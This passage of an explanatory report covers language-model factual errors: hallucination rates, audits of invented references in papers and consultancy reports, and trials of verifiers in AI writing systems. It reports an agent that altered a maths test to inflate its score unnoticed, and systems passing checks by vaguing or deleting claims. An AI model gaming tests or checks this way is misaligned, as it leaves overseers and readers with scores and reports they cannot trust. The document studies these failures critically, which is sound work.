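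Later figures do not form one continuous series. According to AIgazine, an AI news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives these results on prompts that mirror ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

In the newer test, GPT-5 Thinking's rate of incorrect claims is a quarter of the 4.5% in the original test, but its rate of responses with a major error is higher than the original 4.8%. The prompts, the grader, the definitions or the model must have changed between the two tests. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse in the newer test than the model it replaced, so an update does not always reduce errors.

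OpenAI gives reductions instead of rates for GPT-5.5 Instant, a newer default model in ChatGPT. Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a collection of public claims and their sources, records OpenAI's figures as 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, and 37.3% fewer in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Without the starting rates, readers can't tell how many false claims remain. The flagged conversations may also favour the newer model. Errors vary from one model to another, so a new model that was no more accurate overall would probably still get some of the questions right that an earlier model got wrong.

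Developers sometimes correct their published results. In September 2026, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the original run was misconfigured.

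## Fabricated references and claims in published documents

A language model's mistakes reach readers of a published document when the person publishing it and any reviewers and editors all miss them. Researchers have mostly counted one kind of mistake, references to papers that do not exist, because software can look up a title much more easily than it can judge whether a source supports a sentence.

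### Missing papers in four archives

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical journal articles.

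Their program searched two large databases of academic work for the title of each reference and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed websites and other non-academic items, and the program searched again with cleaner titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a final search on Google Scholar found some of those.

An unmatched reference is not necessarily invented, since it may point to an obscure book or a journal that the databases do not cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore do not label individual references. They treat the unmatched share before language models came into wide use as the normal rate of matching failures, and attribute the excess to models:

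invented share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023

If 1.2% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.5% had none in 2025, the estimate would be 0.3%. A regression version of this subtraction gave the following shares for August 2025:

| Archive | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
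| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate 146,932 invented references in these archives for 2025, assuming the trends continued to December. Nearly two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they audited a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022. It then began to rise, most steeply from mid-2024, and was still rising when the data ended.

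The subtraction is accurate only if the rate of ordinary matching failures stayed the same. If that rate had grown by 0.1 percentage points, the true figure for PubMed Central would be 0.17% instead of 0.27%. But the rise appears in all four archives, which store references in different ways, and on arXiv it is larger in papers with more signs of AI writing. A change in matching is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise.

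Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The program checks only titles, so a real title with invented authors passes. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented reference can pass once other authors have copied it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because papers cite them.

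The invented references are spread across many papers, usually with only a few in each. The share of papers with more than half their references unmatched rose by 2 percentage points on SSRN and by less than 0.2 points in the other archives. Papers with a small unmatched share, up to a tenth, increased much more. A typical affected paper therefore looks normal apart from a reference or two, and a reviewer who spot-checks a few references will probably miss them.

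### A second audit finds about a twentieth as many

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, audited 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection. The audit looked up references by their PubMed identifiers, numbers that link to papers' official records. When the record did not match the cited title, a program and then Claude 3.5 Haiku screened out formatting problems such as shortened titles. The system searched four databases for the remaining titles and classed a reference as fabricated if its title was in none of them.

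The system flagged 4,046 references as fabricated in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one flagged reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked 500 entries and estimated the system's precision at 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 are not fabrications. The researchers did not measure what share of all fabricated references the system catches.

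The system probably catches only a small share of fabricated references. In the last quarter of 2025, it found 51.3 per 10,000 papers. If those papers matched the audit's overall average of about 39 references with identifiers each, that is roughly 0.013% of the references checked. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same archive a few months earlier is about 20 times as high.

Most of this gap probably arises because the audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the system could find an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. According to Topaz and colleagues, most of the excluded references are websites, books and reports, but any invented paper without an identifier would be among them too. Both estimates show a steep rise, but Topaz and colleagues' count is better evidence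 that particular references are fake, while Zhao and colleagues' estimate is probably closer to the total.

Journalists at *Nature* checked a smaller sample by hand. For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) worked with Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker. Its software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025, all from five large publishers, by how suspicious their references looked. *Nature*'s news team then tried to find the works cited in the 100 most suspicious publications through their links, a web search and the archives of the cited journals. In 65 publications, at least one reference seemed not to exist. The flagged references were real in another 22, and the remaining 13 publications were unclear.

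That is 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate held for the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would have an invalid reference. For these five publishers, 1.6% is more likely to be too low than too high, because the software marked a few hundred more publications as risky that nobody checked by hand. The estimate of 110,000 also depends on the rest of the literature resembling the output of five big publishers, which can spend more on checking than small ones.

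### The NeurIPS and ICLR cases

The best-known cases come from two AI conferences. GPTZero, which sells a tool for finding invented references, published lists of them for both conferences.

Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* lists 100 hallucinated references in 51 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, although one of its headings gives 53 papers. One paper accounts for at least 13 of the 100 references. At least three reviewers had read each paper.

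Some of the references are plainly fake, with authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname and Others". Others are altered versions of real ones. GPTZero counts a reference as hallucinated if it has an error that is typical of language models and rare in people, such as a reworded title, an added author or a first name guessed from an initial. It excludes spelling mistakes and dead links. One entry on the list cites a real paper but omits two authors and adds one. It would have passed Zhao and colleagues' test, which covers only titles.

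GPTZero says its tool has a 99% catch rate and acknowledges that false alarms are more common than misses. A staff member checked every flag. The company has an interest in finding many errors, but it published each reference with the reason for the verdict, so anyone can check the list.

After publication, the researchers behind one listed paper acknowledged the mistake and supplied the reference they had intended, a real paper with the same first author and a different title. The NeurIPS board suggested a similar cause in a statement that Goldman (2026) quotes in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference. The board, which had told reviewers to flag hallucinations, added that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. This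 is a fair defence of a garbled reference to a real paper, since the evidence exists and a reader can find it with some effort, but it is weaker when the cited paper has no real counterpart.

The figure for ICLR 2026 is much higher. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues scanned 300 papers under review. Their report, *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, lists 50 papers (17%) with at least one hallucinated reference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) gives the result as 60 of 300. Many of the hallucinated references are again real papers with the wrong details. One submission, which had an average reviewer score of 8 out of 10, cited a real paper on image segmentation with every author wrong.

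The 17% probably does not hold for the whole conference. GPTZero later screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000 for people to check. The conference's programme chairs told Naddaf and Quill that about 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations. That is about 5% of the 19,525 valid submissions, and it includes false alarms.

In a retrospective, the ICLR (2026) chairs describe how they checked submissions for hallucinated references. Software compared references with several databases and a web search, but it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to real papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of submissions, checked the flags first, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people looked at each flagged submission. The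 chairs rejected every submission with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal.

They declined to tell *Nature* how many papers this affected. They rejected 779 submissions for breaking rules of any kind, so they rejected at most 4% of submissions for confirmed cases. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, some of which may also have had invented references.

Reviewers for ACL, a leading conference on language technology, caught many non-existent references, but a final software check of papers accepted for 2026 found over 100 more papers that cited non-existent work. The organisers confirmed the results by hand and rejected the papers, although some authors may already have made travel plans.

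Computing education has seen a similar increase from a lower starting point. Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed three hallucinated references at the field's Technical Symposium in 2025 and 17 in 2026. The shares of affected papers in these audits are hard to compare because each one counts something different:

| Audit | Papers | What counts | Share of papers affected |
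|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | PubMed Central, 2025 | No database has the title, and the identifier belongs to another paper | 0.2% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | Accepted at NeurIPS 2025 | Invented papers, and real ones with details that a model probably altered | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five publishers, 2025 | A hand search does not find the cited work | At least 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | Technical Symposium, 2026 | Confirmed hallucinated references | 2.3% |
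| Esau and colleagues | 300 ICLR 2026 submissions | Same as for NeurIPS | 17% |

### How many fakes review removes

Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 papers that arXiv moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these papers were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators reject only a minority of submissions, and the researchers estimate that 78.8% of all invented references got past moderation.

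Journals also seem to catch few of the invented references in the papers they publish. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Grounded AI's co-founder is more optimistic. He told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding, because a journal may reject many manuscripts with fake references, which never enter their sample of published preprints, yet rarely correct the reference lists of the papers it accepts. One journal editor told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, after using plagiarism software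 to compare reference lists and checking the odd-looking ones herself.

After publication, corrections are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

### Whether a model invented the reference

A search can show that a cited paper is missing, but not why. Topaz and colleagues list three possible sources of fabricated references: careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell authorship of papers. People also made citation errors before chatbots existed. *GhostCite* (2026) notes that early studies found wrong names, years and page numbers, and some sources that did not exist.

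The evidence that language models caused the increase in invented references is mostly statistical. The increase followed the spread of chatbots, and across arXiv's subfields the share of invented references rises with estimated AI use (correlation 0.44). This is good evidence about the literature as a whole but weak evidence about any one paper. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If nearly all papers have such signs, finding them in a paper with a fake reference does not establish that a model invented the reference.

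The published rates also do not measure how often models invent references. In one experiment that Naddaf and Quill describe, GPT-4o wrote six literature reviews on mental health, and nearly 20% of its 176 references were fabricated. The share in published documents is far lower, either because authors remove most of the fabricated references or because they take few references straight from a model. Some writing systems now check references during drafting, before an author sees them.

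### Real sources that do not contain the claim

Wikipedia provides the best evidence from published text on whether real sources support the sentences that cite them. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), Wiki Education reviewed the work of participants in its courses, where students and others write for the encyclopedia.

The staff used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to screen all 3,078 articles that participants had created since 2022. Pangram flagged 178, or 5.8%. About half the staff then spent a month checking these articles against their sources.

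Only 7% of the flagged articles, about 12, cited invented sources, which was fewer than expected. More than two thirds failed verification, meaning they cited a real, relevant-looking source that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. A program that only checked that references existed would have passed the great majority of the bad articles. Research agents' links also usually worked, even when the linked page did not support the claim.

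Wiki Education gives no count of sentences, so the two thirds cannot be converted into a flag rate. It is also a share only of the articles that Pangram flagged. Of all 3,078 articles, it amounts to at least 119, or about 4%, and the true share could be higher because the staff did not review the other 2,900. Pangram seems to rarely mistake finished human prose for AI text. It flagged none of the articles from before ChatGPT. Three university researchers and Wiki Education's chief technology officer, who had chosen Pangram, also found that it classed all student edits from 2015 until ChatGPT's launch as human. But a later update, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), acknowledges that the organisation has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses.

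The review also did not include a similar batch of articles that students wrote themselves, so nobody can tell how much of the two thirds to attribute to AI. People also cite real sources for things those sources do not contain, and Naddaf and Quill list such mismatches among the citation problems that predate generative AI. Wiki Education's staff would surely have found some failures in the students' own writing, though probably not in nearly every cited sentence.

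In response, Wiki Education began to scan course participants' edits almost as they made them and to email anyone whose text Pangram flagged. Staff remove flagged text from live articles, and the writer can restore it only after finding the passage that supports each claim. In the second half of 2025, 5% of participants had live edits flagged, compared with the 25% or so that the organisation had expected from the earlier trend.

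### Consultancy reports

Consultancies publish reports without the peer review that a journal requires, and clients and journalists may repeat their claims. People found the known cases by looking for them, so those cases cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is. GPTZero found its recent cases through an automated search for reports with bad citations.

The company reports that more than 30 of the 141 citations in a 234-page Deloitte report are faulty, and it classifies 19 of them as hallucinations. It advertises its tool next to that count and claims that a check would have saved about $5,000 per citation. That figure seems to come from dividing the $98,000 in its article's headline by the 19 hallucinations.

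The evidence against KPMG is stronger because it does not rest on GPTZero alone. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on customer service and AI agents called *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, published in June 2026, examined its 45 citations. Going Concern, an accounting news site, quotes the results:

| Result | Citations |
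|---|---|
| Points accurately to a real source | 5 |
| Real source with a reworded title or invented details | 28 |
| Too vague or faulty to judge | 12 |

By these figures, most of the citations were not fabricated outright. A reader might have traced the 28 to their sources, and some of the 12 might also be real. "Only five of 45 were accurate" is true but could make a reader think the other 40 sources did not exist.

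The report's case studies were a more serious problem. They described how the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London used AI. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*, all four disputed the claims about them, and the *Financial Times* verified the errors that GPTZero had found. The organisations called the claims untrue or misleading, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation.

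GPTZero suspects careless use of an AI search tool. That would fit the reworded titles, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) lists the system and the extent of AI involvement as unconfirmed. The case against the report holds however AI was involved, if at all, because the organisations knew whether they had used AI in the ways the report described.

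## Trials of verifiers inside writing systems

A verifier can also work inside a writing system, where it checks each draft before release and sends the claims it flags back to the writing model. Judging how well this works requires the number of flags per draft, the share of flags that are correct, the share the writing model repairs, and the number of errors left.

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) comes closest to reporting all of these. Its system writes papers from finished experiments. The systems in *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) and *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) also run the experiments. *RH-RAG* (Singh, 2026) describes a system that writes long documents from private files, using small models on an organisation's own computers.

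| System | Flags per draft | Share correct | Share repaired | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoResearchClaw | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No unrecorded values in a hand audit |
| ScientistCrew | About 19 per run, of all kinds | 91% | All | 1.5 per paper, in two papers |
| The Agentic Scientist | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not counted |
| RH-RAG | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Automatic scores only |

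### AutoResearchClaw's register of measured values

AutoResearchClaw takes a research idea through 23 stages to a finished paper. It guards against made-up numbers and references as follows:

1. While the experiments run, software records every value they produce in a register. For each experimental condition, this holds the mean, the standard deviation and the result of each repeated run.
2. The system fills the paper's tables from the register and gives them to the writing agent, which can read the register but not change it.
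3. When the draft is ready, a program extracts every number and looks for a match in the register under the relevant condition.
4. If a number in the abstract, experiments or results section has no match, the system rejects the paper. In other sections, it replaces the number with a visible placeholder.
5. The system looks up each reference in up to four ways. It checks the DOI (a permanent identifier) with Crossref, compares the title with the OpenAlex database, looks up any arXiv identifier and finally tries Semantic Scholar.
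6. A language model labels the reference verified, suspicious or hallucinated, and the system removes the hallucinated ones.

Matching by condition should help catch misattributed numbers, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. The register also has no equivalent of the decoys described earlier.

Their main evidence comes from running the system on ten topics with the checks on and off. They kept the best of three attempts at each topic and had a model score the papers. Three papers passed with the checks on and five with them off. People inspected those five and found that three contained values that appeared in no record of the experiments. They found no such values in the papers written with the checks on.

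Liu and colleagues do not report how many numbers the program rejected or how often the writer corrected one. In a separate experiment on ten topics, each run under seven levels of scripted human guidance, 13 of the 70 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of the 13 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not continue if the experiments have produced no usable measurements. The older agent in MLR-Bench often made up results in the same situation.

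Checking a number against the register does not show whether the number is meaningful. One paper compared eight ways of testing a model on small samples, and a fault in the experiment gave all eight the same result, a bias of exactly zero. The zeros were in the register, so the paper passed the number check. Another program had warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued. In a second run, the system received scripted guidance to make sure that the methods gave different results, and the resulting paper contained a real comparison.

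### ScientistCrew's checks during writing

ScientistCrew divides the work among 30 agents and checks what each one hands to the next. When a check fails, the agent responsible gets the reason and up to two chances to fix the problem. Numbers, citations and claims each have their own check.

For every number the paper may use, an agent writes a few lines of code that calculate it from the raw results. The system reruns this code whenever a writer edits the paper. To check citations, software fetches the abstract of each cited paper, and an auditing model compares the abstract with the sentence that cites the paper. A claim that depends on the body of the cited paper gets the label "unverifiable". To check claims, an agent first lists every claim the paper may make, with its evidence and scope. A second auditing model then compares the draft with this list.

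In five runs, the checks found 85 errors and raised eight false alarms, and the agents fixed all 85 errors. The developers got these figures by reading the logs. Many of the errors were not unsupported claims, and the largest group concerned page layout, such as text too small to read in print. One false alarm came from a check that treated a statement that a result was *not* significant as a claim that it was.

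To test the two auditing models, Nguyen and Bagci redirected five citations to the wrong papers and exaggerated six claims, for example by extending a result from one dataset to two. Over three repetitions, the models caught every planted error. They raised no false alarms on the unaltered citations and two on the unaltered claims.

Errors that the writing agents made themselves were harder to catch. Two people checked finished papers by hand, including two by ScientistCrew and two by a single Claude Code agent that wrote up the same studies in one session:

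| Writer | Wrong numbers | Wrong citations | Overstated claims | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistCrew | 0 of 260 | 0 of 25 | 3 of 86 | 6.0 million |
| Single agent | 1 of 299 | 0 of 28 | 2 of 64 | About 0.06 million |

Each writer left an average of 1.5 errors per paper, although ScientistCrew generated about 90 times as much text along the way. Two papers each are too few to rank the writers. The studies may also have been too easy to show what the number checks can do. They were small and their results were already finished, and the single agent made hardly any numerical errors. Agents that run long experiments and leave many files make far more of them.

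Most of the remaining errors were claims about a wider group than the study had tested. The abstract of one ScientistCrew paper began "Label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers", but the study had tested only one, logistic regression. During the run, the claim auditor had approved a similar sentence because it could link the sentence to a ledger entry about logistic regression. When the researchers ran the same auditor on the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence in the abstract.

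They then added a list of what each study had not tested and compared three versions of the check on all five papers from the hand audit. People had judged five sentences in these papers to be overstated and 173 to be acceptable:

| Check | Overstated sentences caught | Acceptable sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 of 5 | 24 of 173 |
| Auditor with the list | 4 of 5 | 21 of 173 |
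| Software with the list | 2 of 5 | 12 of 173 |

The improvement comes from one extra sentence, and Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the human labels. The result on false alarms is clearer. Even with the list, only four of the auditor's 25 flags were correct according to the human labels, compared with 85 of 93 in the logs. The share of correct flags can therefore be high across all checks but much lower for the check that judges claims.

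### The Agentic Scientist's audit agent

In The Agentic Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, the writing agent submits each manuscript with a list linking claims to the files that support them. Software checks that the links work and the document compiles. In every round of revision, a separate audit agent reads a read-only copy of the files and flags numbers, comparisons and conclusions that contradict or overstate the results. The writing agent then revises the manuscript.

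Before the writing agent starts, a script searches Semantic Scholar, with two other services as backups, and saves 8 to 15 references. The agent may cite only these, not references from memory, and the software rejects any others. This should prevent invented papers, but the agent can still cite a real paper that doesn't support its sentence.

Lange and colleagues do not report how many flags the audit agent raised or how many led to repairs. The best evidence about the errors the system leaves comes from a paper that people wrote with a development version of it and presented at a 2026 conference on artificial life. Before submitting the paper, they changed a claim that one method "significantly exceeds" another to say that it performs "on par". They also removed several citations that did not support their sentences and added important references that the system had missed, including the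 original work on the method. Their edits deleted 10.7% of the draft's words and added 17.5%, but many of these changes did not concern support. The development version may have lacked the current audit agent, so these errors do not show how well that agent works.

The system can also miss a flaw in the experiment behind a number. In two of three runs with one combination of model and software, the agent improved its score on mathematics problems by changing the test. The original test allowed one attempt per problem, but the agent let the model answer each problem several times and took the most common answer. The task instructions had not explicitly forbidden this. None of the automatic checks flagged the change, and a score produced this way would match the experiment's files exactly. Lange and colleagues found the change by inspecting the programs.

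### RH-RAG's loop of searching and rewriting

RH-RAG checks each section of a document before adding it to the rest:

1. The checker removes transitional and stylistic sentences, and a small language model splits the remainder into claims.
2. For each claim, it retrieves five passages from the source documents. A second model labels the claim supported, unsupported or contradicted.
3. It calculates the section's coverage and accepts the section if coverage is at least 0.8.
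4. If coverage is lower, the system turns the failed claims into search queries and looks for more evidence.
5. A revising agent rewrites only the failing sentences, and the checker tries again, for up to three rounds.

Coverage is the share of claims that the checker considers supported. If eight of a section's ten claims pass, coverage is exactly 0.8, and the system accepts the section without trying to repair the two unsupported claims.

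Singh used novels, financial reports and court documents to compare the full system with a version that had no checker. With Mistral-7B as the writer, the checker raised AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the sources, by 3.4 to 4.6 points out of 100, and SummaC, a second such measure, by about 6 points. Both measures use models to judge whether a source supports a text, as the checker does, so some of the gain may come from revising the text until it passes a similar model's test. No one checked by hand how many unsupported claims remained.

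A stricter threshold did not always help. At 0.9, the checker rejected valid claims in legal documents because their wording differed from the retrieved passages. The revising agent then made unnecessary changes, which sometimes left the text less fluent and no more accurate.

### Damage from revision

Revision can also spoil text that was sound. If a draft has *N* claims, of which *U* are unsupported, the number of unsupported claims after revision is:

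U(1 − dr) + h(N − U)

Here *d* is the catch rate, *r* is the share of caught claims that the writer repairs and *h* is the share of sound claims that the revision spoils. If a draft has 100 claims, 20 of them unsupported, and *d* is 75% and *r* is 90%, a revision that spoils no sound claims leaves 6.5 unsupported claims on average. If the revision spoils 5% of the sound claims, 10.5 remain. If it spoils about 17%, it introduces as many unsupported claims as it removes.

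In a January 2026 study, Chen and colleagues, whose adaptation of VeriScore is described earlier, tested how well five research agents revise their reports. A model acting as the user asked each agent to add missing content, change the format, or simply reflect and revise. A judge model scored each report before and after revision against a list of points that a good answer should cover. Averaged over the three kinds of request, 16% to 28% of the points covered in an agent's first report scored lower after revision.

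The table gives the results when the user asked for one missing point. The last column is the average change over three sets of questions, in percentage points:

| Agent | Requested points fully added | Covered points that scored lower | Change in share of cited claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 93.6% | 29.7% | −14.5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 92.6% | 34.3% | −19.5 |
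| LangChain Open Deep Research | 93.0% | 38.6% | −6.9 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 90.2% | 31.5% | No citations |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | −4.8 |

Requests to change only the format also lowered the scores of an average of 21% of covered points. Agents lost earlier corrections too. After one revision, Sonar's reports included 90% of what the user had asked for, but after three they included only 66% of all the requests made so far. A system that rechecks only the sentences it has just changed would miss these losses.

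Chen and colleagues tried having a separate model make the requested changes and preserve everything else. For OpenAI's agent, this cut the share of covered points that scored lower after revision from 29.6% to 10.7% on a smaller set of questions. Although more of the content was preserved, the share of cited claims with support fell by 30.4 percentage points, compared with 22.2 when the agent revised its own report. Agents also lost somewhat less of the existing content when they received several requests together and so had more points to add at once.

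These losses are probably larger than those from a typical verifier flag, because a request for missing content can require new research and a new passage, whereas a flag usually concerns one sentence. RH-RAG limits the damage further by rewriting only the sentences that failed, but Singh does not measure what happens to the other sentences. Some of the apparent loss may also come from inconsistent grading, because any lower score counts as damage, even if the judge graded the same passage differently. The agents are also older than the best current models. Hirsch and colleagues' two small changes to AI-Q avoid the problem because they improve the first draft instead of revising it.

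### Passing the check without better support

A writer can satisfy a verifier by making a claim vaguer. In the earlier bike-share example, "Car traffic in the centre fell by 12% between 2019 and 2022" is a good repair because it keeps the finding and drops the unsupported cause. "Traffic changed after the scheme opened" would also pass but gives the reader very little information. RH-RAG allows vague repairs like this because its revising agent has instructions to "remove or weaken unsupported claims" when it lacks evidence.

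Caution can also lead a writing system to omit a useful result. ScientistCrew wrote a paper comparing ways to outline pets in photographs and correctly described the main improvement as weak. But the abstract focused on the statistical tests and left out the clearest finding, that a simpler approach beat two fully trained models when only 25 labelled images were available.

Deleting unsupported claims raises the coverage score without any new evidence. If seven of a section's ten claims are supported, its coverage is 0.7 and RH-RAG sends it back. If the writer then deletes two unsupported claims, coverage rises to 7/8, or 0.875, and the section passes with one unsupported claim still in it. The section would also pass if the writer instead added five trivial claims that the sources support, because 12/15 is 0.8. Deleting a claim that has no source is often the right decision, but a reader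 can't tell from the final score whether the writer found evidence or removed content. That would require counts of the claims that gained support, became weaker or disappeared, which none of the four papers gives.

In some AutoResearchClaw papers, the system deleted bad citations without repairing the sentences around them. The reference lists then contained fewer fakes, but the claims remained without a source. A verifier that skips uncited claims would no longer check them.

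Searching again can find a passage that the first search missed, but it also gives the verifier more chances to accept an unsupported claim. If each search carries an independent 5% chance of that mistake, the chance of making it at least once in the first check and three more rounds is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A search built from the claim also tends to find passages that resemble it, and may miss evidence against it. SmoothScore's sceptical agent addresses this problem by looking for exceptions and contrary results.

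The Agentic Scientist looks for some sources after writing the text. One agent finds passages in the first draft that need more citations, a script retrieves more papers, and the writer revises those passages. This can correct an omission, such as a missing reference to a competing method, but it can also produce the post-rationalized citations described earlier, in which the source had no influence on the claim.

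A critic's score can rise while the text gets no better. Nguyen and Bagci cite a 2024 paper by Pan, He and colleagues, *Spontaneous reward hacking in iterative self-refinement*, as evidence that this happens when a model repeatedly revises its work to satisfy a critic. The judge in the AutoResearchClaw experiment likewise accepted more papers when the number checks were off, and those papers included the three with unrecorded values.

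In one extreme case, Chen and colleagues asked Sonar to reflect on its reports and revise them. Its average score for presentation rose by about 4 points, but the share of cited claims with support fell by about 61 points, largely because 68% of the revised reports had no citations.
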